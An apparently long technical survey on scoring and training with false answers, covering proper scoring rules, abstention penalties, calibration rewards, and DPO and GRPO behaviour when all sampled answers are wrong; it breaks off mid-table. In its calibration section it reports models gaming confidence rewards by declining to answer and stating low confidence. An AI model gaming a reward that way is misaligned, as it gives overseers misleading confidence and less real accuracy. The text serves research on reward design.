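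Schoenfield defends the discount by considering bets. Suppose someone might be offered a bet on a false statement at a random price between 0 and 1, with a payout of 1 if the statement is true. A person who gives the statement probability x accepts any price below x and so loses x²/2 on average. Someone certain of 4 gives probability 1 to the falsehood "more than 3" and loses 0.5 on average. Someone split evenly between 2 and 4 gives probability 0.5 to each of the falsehoods "more than 3" and "at most 2", and loses an average of 0.25 in total. The ranked probability score is twice this loss.

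Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects Proximity, because it rewards overcommitment to a single falsehood. Suppose a forecaster divides her probability equally among three false descriptions of the evening's weather, then becomes certain of one of them. Dunn thinks she has become less accurate, even if that description is one of the closest to the truth. Both forecasts give the truth no probability, but the first gives no falsehood more than a third.

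Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress*, object that rules of this kind can penalise people for learning something true. Suppose three theories have probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the first is true. An experiment rules out the third, which raises the others to 1/4 and 3/4. The Brier penalty rises from 1.102 to 1.125, although the person has rejected a false theory and become more confident in the true one.

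Dunn's remedy is to give most of the weight to the statements that matter to the people involved, usually the basic ones. This handles one of the historical cases that Lewis and colleagues discuss. When Ignaz Semmelweis found that handwashing by doctors reduced childbed fever, a typical doctor might have given 0.2 to the claim that hands carried the disease and 0.01 to the claim that microbes caused it. Accepting the evidence raises the first to 1. Over all sixteen statements the penalty gets worse, from 6.648 to 7.840. If only the two basic claims and their denials count, it improves from 3.24 to 1.96. (The paper prints 3.266 for the first of these, but its own entries add up to 3.24.)

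The remedy fails when the surviving theory is no closer to the truth than the discarded one. Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light in water counted against Newton's particle theory and supported Huygens's wave theory, though each was half right by modern standards. With plausible starting probabilities, updating on the result raises Dunn's weighted penalty from 1.420 to 2.188. Dunn accepts such increases because belief has become concentrated on one false theory, but Lewis and colleagues find it implausible that this should matter so much.

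The ranked probability score has the same problem. Suppose the true value is 3, and a policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to the values 2, 3 and 4. It then correctly rules out 2, which leaves 1/3 on 3 and 2/3 on 4. The true value has become more probable and the average distance from it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67, but the score has worsened from 0.32 to 0.44.

### Choosing the statements to score

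For answers made up of separate claims, the counterpart of the ranked probability score is the sum of the Brier penalties for each basic claim. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy, and a policy assigns confidence 0.9 to each claim in its answer. "Cold, rainy and windy" then receives a penalty of 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.83, and "cold, dry and still" receives 2.43. Trainers could easily add this penalty to the claim-by-claim scores they already use for biographies.

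However, the penalty on basic claims depends only on each claim's individual probability, not on how the claims fit together. If it is hot and rainy, a report split evenly between "hot and rainy" and "cold and dry" scores the same as one split evenly between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", because both give all four basic claims probability 0.5. Yet only the first report gives the truth any probability.

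The choice of statements can also spoil a score on a simple scale. Schoenfield shows that scoring every unbroken range, such as "between 2 and 4", instead of only "at most k", treats values near the middle unfairly because they belong to more ranges. If the possible values are 1 to 4 and the truth is 1, certainty in 3 and certainty in 4 each get six ranges wrong, so they tie even though 3 is closer to the truth. As with the hotel rooms, the right choice also depends on the purpose. A host planning a game for pairs cares whether the number of guests is even, not whether it is at most fifteen.

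A more flexible approach keeps the complete answers and gives larger weights to the ones further from the truth. Douven proves that this always makes the rule improper, because the weights then depend on which answer is true. Under one such rule, David's honest probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for A, B and C have an expected penalty of 0.123, but he could lower it to 0.118 by reporting 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he adopted those numbers as his beliefs and kept repeating the process, he would end up at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, and so would Emma and Frank, whatever they believed at first.

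Douven thinks improper rules are acceptable for judging forecasts afterwards, provided the forecasters don't know the rule. Mărginean similarly proposes setting the weights once the truth is known, and scoring only complete answers, which blocks a step in Oddie's proof. But keeping the rule secret doesn't help in training, because training adjusts a policy's reports towards whatever the rule rewards, even if the policy is never shown the rule. A policy in David's position would learn to report 0.306 for something that happens 40 percent of the time.

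McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, shows that a scoring rule can be both proper and somewhat sensitive to distance for any finite set of answers, with any distances between them. His rule treats each pair of answers as a single answer, applies the logarithmic rule to it, and adds up the penalties, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. Probability placed near the truth therefore earns more credit than probability placed far away. For example, with weights of 1/(1 + distance), a report that gives 0.2 to the true value 3 and 0.8 to 4 gets a penalty of about 5.15, compared with 5.42 if the 0.8 is on 5. But the guarantee applies only to reports that give the truth some probability. When the truth is 3, certainty in 4 and certainty in 5 both get an infinite penalty. McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded rule could also be proper and sensitive to distance in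 this way.

None of these replies shows a mistake in Oddie's proof, but Proximity seems the better principle for a trainer to give up. Without it, the policy gets some extra reward for hedging between wrong answers. That is a real problem, but a smaller one than losing propriety, which would make the policy's stated probabilities unreliable. The conflict also disappears when a policy commits to one value, because the ranked probability score is then the distance from the truth.

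### When the policy says "I don't know"

"I don't know" is the limiting case of an incomplete answer because, like "hot or not hot", it leaves every complete answer open. How it compares with a false answer depends on the measure.

Suppose the possible values are 1 to 5, the true value is 3, and "I don't know" is treated as an even spread of probability. The average distance from the truth is then 1.2 for "I don't know", which is worse than 1 for "four" but better than 2 for "five". The ranked probability score gives "I don't know" 0.4, which is better than the score for certainty in any false value. Scoring by average distance therefore encourages a guess that is likely to be close, while the ranked probability score encourages admitting ignorance.

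Most tests of language models score neither confidence nor abstention. They only mark answers right or wrong, so "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this leads models to keep guessing, as students do when wrong answers lose no marks. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading even a blind guess scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know".

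A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above 0 only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a trainer should therefore set

λ = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which would set the threshold at about 0.67.) With a penalty of 1, a blind guess at a birthday loses about 0.99 points on average.

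Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring and to state the threshold in the instructions. They doubt that extra tests for made-up answers would change much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

Researchers have also used such penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods, TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. Since a fixed penalty trains a model to use a single confidence threshold, the paper proposes training one model to follow whatever confidence target a user sets. Researchers can also change the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" sets the threshold at 0.3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In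 Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

All these schemes treat every wrong answer alike and have no natural way to credit partial knowledge. If someone was born on 28 September, "30 September" is wrong by two days, and "some time in autumn" is true but vague. A grader with only three outcomes must mark the first wrong and may well count the second as no answer.

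The penalty could instead grow with the size of the error. If an answer at distance d from the truth scores 1 − d/D and "I don't know" scores 0, answering is worthwhile whenever the expected distance is less than D. Take again the policy that gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to the values 2, 3 and 4. "Three" has only a 20 percent chance of being right, so with a fixed penalty of 1 the policy should abstain. But the expected distance of "three" is 0.8, so if D is 1.2, the average distance of an empty answer, the policy should say "three". This scoring suits users who need an estimate rather than the exact value.

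### Training with calibration rewards

A policy that states its confidence can leave the decision about abstaining to the user. For this to work, the policy must be calibrated, meaning that answers it states with confidence 0.7 are right about 70 percent of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

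reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

A wrong answer at confidence q earns −q². A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a right answer at 0.3 earns 0.51.

Honest reporting minimises the expected Brier penalty, so the policy does best by stating confidence p in an answer that has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

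Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The correctness reward removes this incentive, but only if the penalty is bounded and its weight isn't too large. If the logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error at confidence 0 earns 0. Doubling the Brier penalty can also make the deliberate error score higher, since an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right then earns −0.12 on average.

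*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models learn to exploit some confidence rewards. With one exception, accuracy fell under two exploitable rewards, one logarithmic and one Brier. The models mostly exploited them by declining to answer, which the grader counted as wrong, and stating a low confidence. Less accurate models generally did this more. A logarithmic reward with a smaller weight and a minimum confidence of 1/202 didn't cause the problem.

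Damani and colleagues tested their own reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. In one set of experiments, they used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

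| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions, though an error of 0.21 is still large. Training for correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets worse than before training.

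Later methods change where the confidence comes from. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-style penalty to the model's probabilities for different confidence words or numbers, and proves that the model does best by choosing the word or number closest to its real chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to consider a distribution over answers instead of a single answer, which is the kind of report the ranked probability score needs.

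Calibration makes a policy's errors less misleading but not smaller. The HotpotQA model was still wrong on 38 percent of the questions, and its reward scored a near miss the same as an absurd answer given with equal confidence.

The formula could include distance by replacing correctness with a closeness score from 0 to 1 and having the policy estimate that score for its answer. Honest estimates would still earn the highest expected reward, because the expected squared penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the true average closeness. The expected reward would then be the average closeness minus its variance, so the policy would favour answers whose closeness is predictable.

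This matters in cases like the earlier weather example, where an overseer knows that exactly one of hot, rainy and windy is absent. If closeness is the share of features an answer gets right, "hot, rainy and windy" is certain to score 2/3 and would earn 0.67. "Cold, rainy and windy" has a one in three chance of being completely right, but would earn about 0.46 on average. Damani and colleagues' reward ranks them the other way, giving 0 to the known falsehood and about 0.11 to the guess.

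## How a ranking of false answers changes a model in training

A trainer can use a ranking of false answers to label pairs for preference training or to set rewards for reinforcement learning. Both methods usually evaluate answers relative to one another, which affects what a policy learns when all its answers to a question are wrong.

### Preference pairs record only differences

Developers often train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns two rewards into the probability of preferring one answer to the other:

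probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for each pair is

loss = −log(probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

If the chosen answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Rewards of −5 and −7 give the same figures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

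Ranking "nine planets" over "nine billion planets" trains the reward model in the same way as ranking "eight planets" over "nine billion planets", even though both answers in the first pair are false. Each pair raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and the loss does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true.

Other pairs can restore some of the missing information. If the data also include "eight" over "nine", the reward model can rank all three answers. A trainer who prefers an admission of ignorance to a near miss can add a pair in which "I don't know" beats "nine". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings, also allows a "both bad" verdict, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for it.

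### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. An answer's implied reward is

β × log(policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of the answer)

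where β is a setting that trainers often put between 0.03 and 0.1. DPO uses these implied rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes the result as the foundation of modern preference methods.

The loss falls whenever the gap between the two implied rewards grows, even if both answers become less likely. The table shows two possible results of training a model to prefer "nine" to "nine billion", with β at 0.1.

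| | "Nine" | "Nine billion" | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| "Nine" gains | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.648 |
| Both answers lose | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.616 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the probability of the chosen answer has halved.

This often happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both the chosen and the rejected answers became much less likely after DPO, even on test data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the effect with a single question and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

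Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model chooses its next word by comparing an internal vector with a vector for each word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. The more similarly the model represents the two answers, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this.

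Wrong-over-wrong pairs are probably prone to this effect, because two near misses tend to resemble each other. Making a false answer less likely does no harm in itself, but the result depends on whether the lost probability goes to the truth or to something worse.

When both answers in a pair are false, DPO doesn't direct the model toward the truth. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that a training step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the pairs. The theorem can't be exactly right for real networks, since "Yes" gained probability without appearing in any pair. But any change in such an answer's probability is a side effect, and nothing in the loss makes that change favour the truth.

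According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that does appear in the data becomes more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies. If "nine" appears only in pairs with worse answers, it always wins, so training keeps making it more likely. That changes only when the data include pairs in which "eight" beats it.

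### Does it matter how good the chosen answer is?

Although the loss depends only on differences, the trained model also depends on the quality of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to score quality and built sets of pairs with similar quality gaps but better or worse answers in the chosen position. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a comparison model. Raising the quality of the chosen answers increased this rate from 24.3 to 33.0 percent when the gap was large, and from 21.3 to 28.4 percent when it was small. *AIR* (2025) also found that training on pairs of answers scoring about 9 and 7 out of 10 produced better models than training on pairs scoring 3 and 1.

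*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that training on low-scoring pairs worked slightly better than training on high-scoring ones with one model and slightly worse with another. However, the two answers in each pair had identical scores, so the labels contained little to learn from.

Training on pairs of poor answers can still help. In another experiment by Pan and colleagues, training on pairs that favored the second-worst answer over the worst raised the preference rate from 12.7 to 25.8 percent, while pairs that favored the best over the worst raised it to 36.5 percent. The scores measure general quality, so a low-scoring answer might be true but badly written, and the results are only indirect evidence about false answers.

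Wrong-over-wrong pairs seem particularly unsuitable when trainers keep the chosen answers fixed and draw the rejected ones from the policy as it changes, which is a common set-up. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then does almost the same thing as training the policy to imitate the chosen answers, and the two methods gave similar results in their tests. If the chosen answer is "nine", the policy learns to say "nine" even though it is false.

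### Groups in which every answer is wrong

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular form of reinforcement learning for questions with checkable answers. The policy answers the same question several times, often eight or sixteen, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

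If every answer in a group is wrong and the checker gives each one 0, the average is also 0 and so is every advantage. The policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens when every answer is right.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35 percent of questions had no correct answer in their group during training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on about 216,000 mathematics problems to estimate how often a group gives no signal because its answers are all wrong or all right. Their estimate was 44 percent for groups of eight answers and 17 percent for groups of 64.

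Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training. The share of questions with only wrong answers had a strong negative correlation (−0.86) with relative test performance. This doesn't show that having more of these questions causes poor performance, because a weaker model will both fail more training questions and do worse on the test.

### Rewarding closeness within a group

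A policy can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong if the reward measures how close each one is to the correct answer. Suppose the reward for a planet count is minus one tenth of its error, with a minimum of −1, so the correct answer, "eight", earns 0. If the policy answers "ten", "fourteen", "sixteen" and "eighteen", the average reward is −0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.30.

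| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten" | −0.2 | +0.45 | +1.52 |
| "Fourteen" | −0.6 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| "Sixteen" | −0.8 | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| "Eighteen" | −1.0 | −0.35 | −1.18 |

The training step reinforces two false answers. One of them, "fourteen", is off by six and is reinforced only because the other answers lower the average reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference into a large update. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, whether the policy reasoned its way to it or guessed. With a closeness reward, a false answer can get the same advantage if it earns −0.99 and the other fifteen earn −1. An overseer estimating closeness could easily be off by 0.01, so noise might push the policy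 strongly. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so a small difference in reward produces only a small difference in advantage.

### The objection that failures should never gain

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, an early version of the paper on the CoRPO method, regard positive advantages for failures as a flaw in GRPO. They argue that the aim of training on checkable tasks is to produce correct answers, not to find out which of two answers is less wrong. A failure is an answer whose reward is below the level for a correct answer, and it gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group average. This happens often on hard questions, where most answers fail and the average is therefore low. In one batch from early in a training run, 18 percent of all answers were failures with positive advantages.

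In the experiments, the policy rated two solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. In one example, it rated the wrong program higher and received a reward of −1. Its group averaged −1.125, so the mistake had an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the group's standard deviation. A group of eight would have this average if seven attempts received −1 and one received −2. GRPO would then reinforce the seven failed attempts because the eighth scored lower.

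CoRPO prevents this by changing the baseline, the number that GRPO subtracts from each reward:

baseline = the larger of the group average and the minimum reward for a correct answer

If that minimum is 0, the advantage of each of the four planet counts equals its reward, from −0.2 for "ten" to −1 for "eighteen". Less wrong answers are still penalized less, but no false answer has a positive advantage. Once a group's average reward rises above the minimum, CoRPO uses the average instead, as GRPO does, and false answers still have negative advantages.

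However, a false answer with a negative advantage can still become more likely. Suppose a simple policy has one adjustable score for each answer and currently gives each of the four planet counts a probability of 1/4. Penalising one answer lowers its score by three quarters of the penalty and raises each of the others by one quarter. Under CoRPO, the score for "ten" falls by 0.15 from its own penalty and rises by 0.60 from the penalties on the other three. The net gain is 0.45, the same as if the trainer subtracted the group average instead.

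Bay and Yearick use the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the answers. On a question so hard that the group average never reaches CoRPO's minimum, the baseline is constant, so over many groups the less wrong answers should still gain on the others. The objection that failures should never gain therefore applies partly to graded rewards themselves, whatever the baseline.

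The choice of baseline does affect individual updates. When all the advantages in a group are negative, some probability moves to answers outside the group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that purely negative training shifts probability towards alternatives the model already favours. In the simple policy, the effect on the score of an answer outside the group is proportional to that answer's probability. The penalties don't identify which of these answers is true, so a false one with probability 0.3 would get a boost 300 times as large as a true one with probability 0.001.

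CoRPO's results are mixed. In the later version of the paper, a model trained with CoRPO to check code was right slightly less often on code than one trained with GRPO (65.5 against 67.1 percent), but slightly more often on mathematics (61.7 against 60.2 percent). When the training was on mathematics, the CoRPO model did worse than the GRPO model on mathematics and about equally well on code.

### When training still reaches the truth

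If a closeness measure gives its highest score only to the complete truth, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the true answer. The ranking of false answers then makes no difference to the best policy. (The share of supported claims in a text fails this condition, because an incomplete but true answer also gets full marks.)

But many trainers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, which changes what the best policy is. According to a formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

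starting probability × e^(reward / β)

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "eight" starts at 0.001 and "nine" at 0.3, β is 0.1, and the closeness reward for "eight" is 0.1 higher than for "nine". The best policy is still about 110 times as likely to answer "nine" as "eight". With a right/wrong reward, the difference between the two rewards is 1, and "eight" becomes about 73 times as likely as "nine". The truth overtakes the near miss only if the rewards differ by more than 0.57. A measure can therefore rank every answer correctly and still leave the policy with the wrong answer, because it gives near misses too much credit.

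Even without this penalty, the policy has to produce the true answer before training can reward it. A true answer with probability 0.001 is missing from 99.2 percent of groups of eight samples. In those groups, a closeness reward reinforces the false answer closest to the true one.

In the simple policy with one score per answer, a near miss can come to dominate. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.001 for "eight", which is correct, 0.099 for "nine" and 0.9 for "eighteen", and the rewards are 0, −0.1 and −1. The average update at first raises the score of "nine" about 88 times as fast as that of "eight", because the policy hardly ever produces "eight", even though its reward is higher. If we follow the average updates without dividing by the standard deviation, the probability of "eight" has fallen to about 0.0005 by the time "nine" makes up 98 percent of answers. At that point,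 a group of eight sampled answers has a 99.6 percent chance of not including the correct one. Training would eventually reach "eight", since its reward is still the highest, but extremely slowly.

A right/wrong reward avoids this because it has no effect until the true answer appears in a group. This happens in about one group in 125, and training then strongly reinforces the true answer. A closeness reward weakens that reinforcement. The table gives the GRPO advantages for a group with one "eight", six "nines" and one "eighteen".

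| Reward | "Eight" | Each "nine" | "Eighteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Closeness only | +0.66 | +0.33 | −2.63 |
| Closeness, plus 1 for a correct answer | +2.14 | −0.05 | −1.84 |

With closeness alone, the six near misses together receive three times as much reinforcement as the correct answer. A bonus for the correct answer restores most of its advantage and stops the near misses from gaining in this group. It also makes the reward for "eight" 1.1 higher than for "nine", which is more than enough to overcome the penalty for moving away from the starting model in the earlier example. CoRPO needs a bonus too, because a correct answer that receives only the minimum reward has an advantage of 0 whenever the group average is below that minimum. A bonus has no effect in groups without a correct answer.

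These calculations treat every answer as separate, but in a real network, reinforcing one answer also affects others. If a policy reaches "nine" by sound reasoning with one slip at the end, reinforcing that reasoning may make "eight" more likely too. If it reaches "nine" from a mistaken belief that Pluto is a planet, reinforcing the answer probably strengthens the mistake. The answer is off by one either way, so a reward based only on the number is the same in both cases.

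### Temporary credit for progress

Reinforcement learning has an older way to give partial credit without changing the best policy. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a trainer can safely add rewards of a particular form, known as potential-based shaping. The trainer gives each intermediate state a number called its potential, such as an estimate of how close a partial solution is to completion. Each step then earns the change in potential. (If later rewards count for less, the formula includes a discount.)

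Suppose the potential of a partial proof rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the proof then ends with a mistake. Shaping gives each of the three good steps a reward of 0.3. The potential at the end is always 0, so the last step gets a reward of −0.9 and the total is 0. A successful proof also gets a total of 0 from shaping, so the two proofs differ only in the reward for success. A closeness reward on the final answer would instead leave the failed proof with 0.9.

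Shaping adds the same total reward to every attempt, so it prevents a near miss from becoming the goal but can't rank finished answers. It also does little for ordinary GRPO, which gives every word of an answer the same advantage, based on the total reward. A group of failures still has equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from it. Shaping is more useful in methods that credit each step mainly for the rewards that soon follow. A question with a one-step answer, such as the number of planets, has no intermediate steps to reward.

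### Leaving out or rescuing the all-wrong group

A trainer can also leave the wrong answers unranked. A method called DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples other questions until the batch is full. This avoids reinforcing near misses, but it uses more computation. If 35 percent of questions yield only wrong answers, replacing them requires sampling about 1.5 times as many questions. DAPO also leaves out the hardest questions, such as the 4 percent of problems in Bay and Yearick's data that Llama-3.1-8B failed to solve in 64 attempts.

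Zhang and colleagues instead spend extra attempts on questions that have produced only wrong answers, stopping when a correct one appears or the budget runs out. This increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 26 percent. For groups that remain all wrong, they replace the average reward of 0 with an estimate that is never 0. With no successes in eight attempts, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.1, so every answer gets a negative advantage. But every answer in the group gets the same penalty, whether it is "nine" or "nine billion". Together with other changes, these steps cut total computation by about 48 percent and matched or improved on GRPO's accuracy.

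When the trainer knows the correct answer, the simplest fix is to add it to the group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a model to choose the better of two descriptions of a person's emotions. If all four sampled choices are wrong, it adds the right one with an advantage of +u and gives each wrong choice −u. Here u is one minus the model's probability for the right choice, so the correction is largest when that probability is lowest.

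Their model can also earn partial credit for locating and correcting errors in the worse description, but only if its main choice is right. In their tests on descriptions with deliberate errors, this condition raised the score from 81.5 to 85.6, and adding the correct choice to groups where every answer was wrong raised it to 88.2. The task has only two possible choices, so the model can easily produce the missing one. But a reference solution to a long problem may be unlike anything the model would write, and an unsolved problem has no reference solution to add.

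### Rewarding the most popular answer

When the correct answer is unknown, some trainers use a majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Closeness to the truth doesn't affect the reward, so when every answer in the group is false, "nine billion" may earn the reward instead of "nine" if more attempts produced it.

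Rewarding the majority answer can penalize correct answers that the policy already produces. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of 32 answers in which 18 share the same error, 10 are correct and 4 make other errors. The 18 matching answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Under GRPO's formula, each of the 18 has an advantage of about +0.88 and each correct answer has one of about −1.13. The next group is likely to contain more of the popular error and fewer correct answers, so later updates can reinforce the error further.

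The overall accuracy of these rewards can hide the problem. Shen and colleagues checked the rewards during a training run on mathematics problems and found that about 94 percent were right. This figure is high partly because a wrong answer outside the majority correctly earns 0. If 32 answers are all wrong and only two of them agree, 30 of the 32 rewards are right, but training reinforces only the two wrong answers that agree. Late in the run, 82 percent of the reward errors were wrong answers that earned 1.

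Majority voting can still help if the policy's most common answer is usually right. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 14.0 to 20.2 percent, while training with the true answers reached 24.7 percent. To check the winner of each vote, Shen and colleagues trained a separate model on other problems with known answers. If this checker rejects the winner, it checks the runner-up, and if it rejects both, every answer earns 0. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, accuracy reached 24.8 percent, about the same as with the true answers.

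## Experiments with training on wrong answers only

In theory, training on a ranking of false answers can lead a policy to the truth or leave it stuck on an answer that is close but still false. Yao and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024 by training a language model only on pairs of false answers. Its errors became smaller and it was right somewhat more often, but it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to these improvements.

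### How well models ranked false answers

The experiment used the four tasks for which the researchers had written formulas to measure how close an answer is to correct: filling three blanks, finding shortest routes, writing biographies and answering commonsense questions. They took 380 shortest-route questions and 625 questions from each of the other tasks. Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered every question ten times. The researchers then used the answer key to remove the correct answers and paired the wrong ones.

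They tried four main ways of ranking a pair without the key:

- Frequency: the answer that the model gave more often wins.
- Token probability: the answer whose words the model found more probable wins.
- Pairwise choice: a judge model reads both answers and picks one.
- Scores: a judge model rates five answers at once from 0 to 5, and the higher rating wins.

They also tested whether dropping doubtful pairs helped. For pairwise choices, they dropped verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. For the other methods, they kept only the pairs with the widest gaps. The table shows how often each method agreed with the formulas.

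| Method | Pairs kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | Widest tenth | 47.4% |
| Frequency | Widest tenth | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o's token probabilities (its own answers only) | Widest tenth | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o's pairwise choices | All | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o's pairwise choices | Same verdict in both orders | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o's scores | All | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o's scores | Widest half | 64.1% |
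| GPT-4o's scores | Widest tenth | 70.9% |

The 39.3 percent figure is below chance because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The best figure, 70.9 percent, applies only to the tenth of pairs on which the scores differed most. A trainer can probably discard the other nine tenths, since false answers are easy to produce.

GPT-4o was much better at recognising a nearly correct answer than at ranking poor ones. On the pairs with the widest gap in the fill-in task, it preferred an answer with two correct blanks to an answer with one 87 percent of the time, but it preferred an answer with one correct blank to an answer with none only 53 percent of the time. On a harder set of graph problems and chess puzzles, its best method from the main tasks fell to 54 percent.

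GPT-4o also ranked its own false answers badly. With scores and the widest gaps, its agreement averaged 52 percent over the four tasks, compared with 69 percent on Llama's answers and 72 percent on GPT-3.5's. The much weaker Llama-3-8B averaged 65 percent on GPT-4o's answers, so GPT-4o's low agreement seems to come partly from judging its own work, not just from its errors being harder to rank. All these models are old now, and current ones may well do better.

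### What training on the rankings achieved

The researchers next trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, using 4,000 pairs per run. The labels came from GPT-4o's checked pairwise choices, from its scores on the pairs with the widest half or widest tenth of score gaps, or from the closeness formulas. The false answers came either from Llama alone or from all three models. The table averages the eight combinations of these four labeling methods and two answer sources for each task. Closeness runs from 0 to 1 and is measured only on answers that were still wrong.

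| Task | Closeness of wrong answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling three blanks | 0.47 → 0.52 | 55.5% → 58.7% | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Shortest routes | 0.75 → 0.83 | 14.2% → 22.5% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
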